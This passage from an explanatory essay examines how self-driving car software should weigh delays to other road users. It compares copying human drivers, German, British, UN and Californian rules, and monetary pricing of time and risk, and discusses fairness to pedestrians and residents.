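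The experiments also differ from many encounters on the road. In a social dilemma, everyone gains if everyone cooperates, so a generous player can hope for something in return, but a passenger whose car waits for a pedestrian may get nothing back. Research on fatal choices gives some reason for optimism. Mayer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Frank and colleagues in which most people preferred to sacrifice the passenger even when they judged abstract scenarios from the passenger's perspective. It is unclear whether the same holds for a few seconds of delay, where the choice feels much less serious.

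Letting each passenger choose can make traffic worse, even if passengers are considerate on average. In the simulation study of courtesy, traffic did better under two of the strategies when all vehicles had the same level of courtesy than when the level varied around the same average. This is a modest argument for giving all vehicles the same setting.

### Copying human drivers

A company could avoid explicitly choosing how much weight to give other road users by training its software to copy human drivers' habits. People are used to these habits and can predict them. Habits also differ between places, so a car trained on recordings of local drivers would suit local expectations.

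But recordings of human drivers include bad driving that goes unpunished. Suppose 70% of drivers at a crosswalk fail to stop for someone waiting at the kerb. Software that copies them faithfully will also fail to stop 70% of the time, and the bad local habit will spread to every car in the fleet.

The British government's draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles, published in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), deal with part of this problem. When a company uses data from human drivers to show that its vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who obey traffic rules and are neither impaired nor distracted. If developers selected their training data in the same way, they would remove drivers who illegally fail to stop, but they would keep legal but inconsiderate driving, such as merges that make somebody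 brake.

Estimating people's reward from their driving doesn't solve this either. Knox and colleagues see no way to check a learned reward without already knowing what it should have been. Recordings of driving are therefore more useful for predicting what other drivers will do than for deciding how much they should count.

### What the law requires

The best reason to let governments decide is that they answer to people who never ride in an automated car. Any member of the public could respond to the British consultation, for example, without technical expertise. A government can do more for those people if its rules cover delay and inconvenience as well as danger.

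Germany has the broadest duty. Section 1 of its road traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013, last amended in January 2026), requires constant care and mutual consideration. It also prohibits road users from harming or endangering others, or hindering or annoying them more than the circumstances make unavoidable.

This rule gives a plausible answer on the slip road. If nobody is queuing behind the car, it can avoid delaying the drivers on the main road by waiting. If three cars are queuing, the car delays somebody whether it waits or merges, so some hindrance is unavoidable. But the rule does not mention the time that a considerate driver gives up. Read literally, it could make a car wait four minutes to spare someone else a one-second delay, so a lot depends on what counts as "the circumstances". The federal guidance on section 1, the *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur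 Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (VwV-StVO)* (2001), also makes safety the highest aim.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is mainly about safety. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, and the safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers.

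The word "considerate" appears in the draft principles in relation to pedestrians, cyclists, children, older and disabled people and others at greater risk, but under a principle about interacting with them safely. Another principle requires vehicles to follow the Highway Code, which would include any advice it gives on courtesy. But a car that safely and legally delayed other drivers by a few seconds at every junction could probably satisfy all ten principles. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

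The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems goes a little further. A UN forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

Its general standard is again the safety of a competent and careful human driver, but paragraph 6.1.2.3 deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April, Britain proposed guidance on what this means, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. Under the proposal, a car may join from a slip road or wait to turn across traffic, even if other people have to adjust their speed. The paragraph therefore covers delay, but the proposal does not define how much is unreasonable.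 UN rules on lane changes are more precise because they limit how hard a car may make the driver behind brake. Delegates were still reviewing the guidance in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

California relies on enforcement. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The limit is 24 hours if the officer reasonably believed that the car put others at risk of injury and marked the notice for priority review. Companies whose cars break the law repeatedly or seriously could eventually lose their permits, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets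 on California streets*. A notice can address delays to other road users only if the car caused them by breaking a traffic law, such as by illegally blocking the road.

| Rule | Does it cover danger? | Does it cover delay and inconvenience? | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road traffic code, section 1 | Yes | Yes, if avoidable | In force |
| UK Act and safety principles | Yes | Only indirectly | Act passed, principles in draft |
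| UN regulation | Yes | Only unreasonable disruption to traffic | Open to objections until January 2027 |
| California's notices | If the car breaks a traffic law | If the car breaks a traffic law | In force |

None of these rules sets a weight for the software to use, which is probably sensible. If a law required an angle of 45 degrees, companies could change the units of their rewards and comply with cars that behave very differently. A regulator could instead limit the result, such as the average delay a fleet causes other people per kilometre, and leave the software to the company.

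The main argument against relying on regulators is that they have other priorities. The British government proposed to keep the careful-and-competent standard partly because it expected a higher one to postpone the arrival of automated vehicles. California has collected figures such as miles per collision, which, as Knox and colleagues note, count only distance and one kind of bad event. A regulator will find it hard to limit delay if it does not collect figures on it.

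### Pricing every outcome in money

Whoever decides has to weigh seconds of travel time against injuries. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money and adding up the gains and losses of everyone affected. The price of each outcome could be based on what people are willing to pay to gain or avoid it.

Governments already have a figure for the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on small reductions in that risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,160 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2020.

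This works well for everyday manoeuvres. Suppose pulling out saves a passenger 4 seconds but adds a 1 in 100 million chance that somebody dies. The risk costs $11.6 million ÷ 100 million, or 11.6 cents. At $20 an hour, the 4 seconds are worth only 2.2 cents, so the car should wait.

Converting a reward's weights into money also makes careless choices easier to spot. In the reward by Min and colleagues described at the start, 20 overtakes offset the penalty for one collision. If each overtake saved ten seconds, a collision would count the same as 200 seconds of lost time, or about $1.11.

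Time is harder to price fairly. Richer people can generally pay more to save an hour, so a price based on willingness to pay, or directly on income, gives their time more weight. The table uses the slip-road merge again, where the car gains 4 seconds and the other drivers lose 5.

| Value of passenger's hour | Value of other drivers' hour | Passenger's gain | Other drivers' loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
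| $20 | $20 | 2.2 cents | 2.8 cents | Wait |
| $60 | $20 | 6.7 cents | 2.8 cents | Merge |
| $20 | $60 | 2.2 cents | 8.3 cents | Wait |

Once the passenger's time is worth more than 1.25 times the other drivers' time, the car goes first. The other drivers still lose their 5 seconds and receive no payment. The car would also have to guess their incomes, perhaps from the neighbourhood or the age of their cars, so it would cut in more often in poorer areas.

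A designer can avoid this by using one value of time for everyone, much as the Department of Transportation uses one value for every life. This would ignore differences in urgency, but a car can rarely detect those.

A city could also correct the incentive problem directly by charging the company for the delay its cars cause. In the example at the start of this section, the pushier setting earns the company 30 cents a ride and costs other drivers 60 cents. A 60-cent charge would turn the company's gain into a 30-cent loss, giving it a reason to switch the setting off. The city would not need to see the reward function, but it would need to measure the delay reliably. The delayed drivers would benefit only indirectly, since the city would keep the money.

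### Who bears the burden

Adding up gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses. A driver who brakes for a robotaxi may later ride in one, or merge in front of one that leaves her a gap, so over a year her gains and losses may roughly balance. Someone who walks everywhere and cannot afford the rides mostly loses time. If cars that don't stop delay her by ten seconds at each of six crossings a day, that adds up to a minute a day, or about six hours a year.

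Residents can be in a similar position. When Waymos backed up in an Atlanta cul-de-sac, the people who lived there had the cars outside their homes whether or not they used them. A company that listens mainly to its customers will hear from such people only by chance.

More courtesy does not necessarily spread the burden more evenly. In the simulation study of courtesy, a strategy labeled "altruism" was safer in moderate and heavy traffic than one labeled "egoism", but it was also less fair and worse for traffic flow. Designers therefore need to check fairness separately.

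The British draft principles say that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and the government says that improving road safety overall should not make any group less safe. Suppose automated cars cut serious injuries in a town from 100 a year to 60, but those to pedestrians and cyclists rose from 30 to 35. That increase would conflict with this principle even though the total fell. There is no equivalent protection if the same people lose time.

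The government could include delay to other road users when it decides what to monitor. The Act requires a yearly report on how self-driving vehicles perform, and the government has not yet chosen the measures. It left a numerical safety target out of the draft principles, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Delay is easier to measure because it can occur on every trip, while serious crashes are rare. The report could list the average wait at crossings, the delay to cyclists and the delay to drivers separately, and compare neighbourhoods where many people use the service with those where few do.
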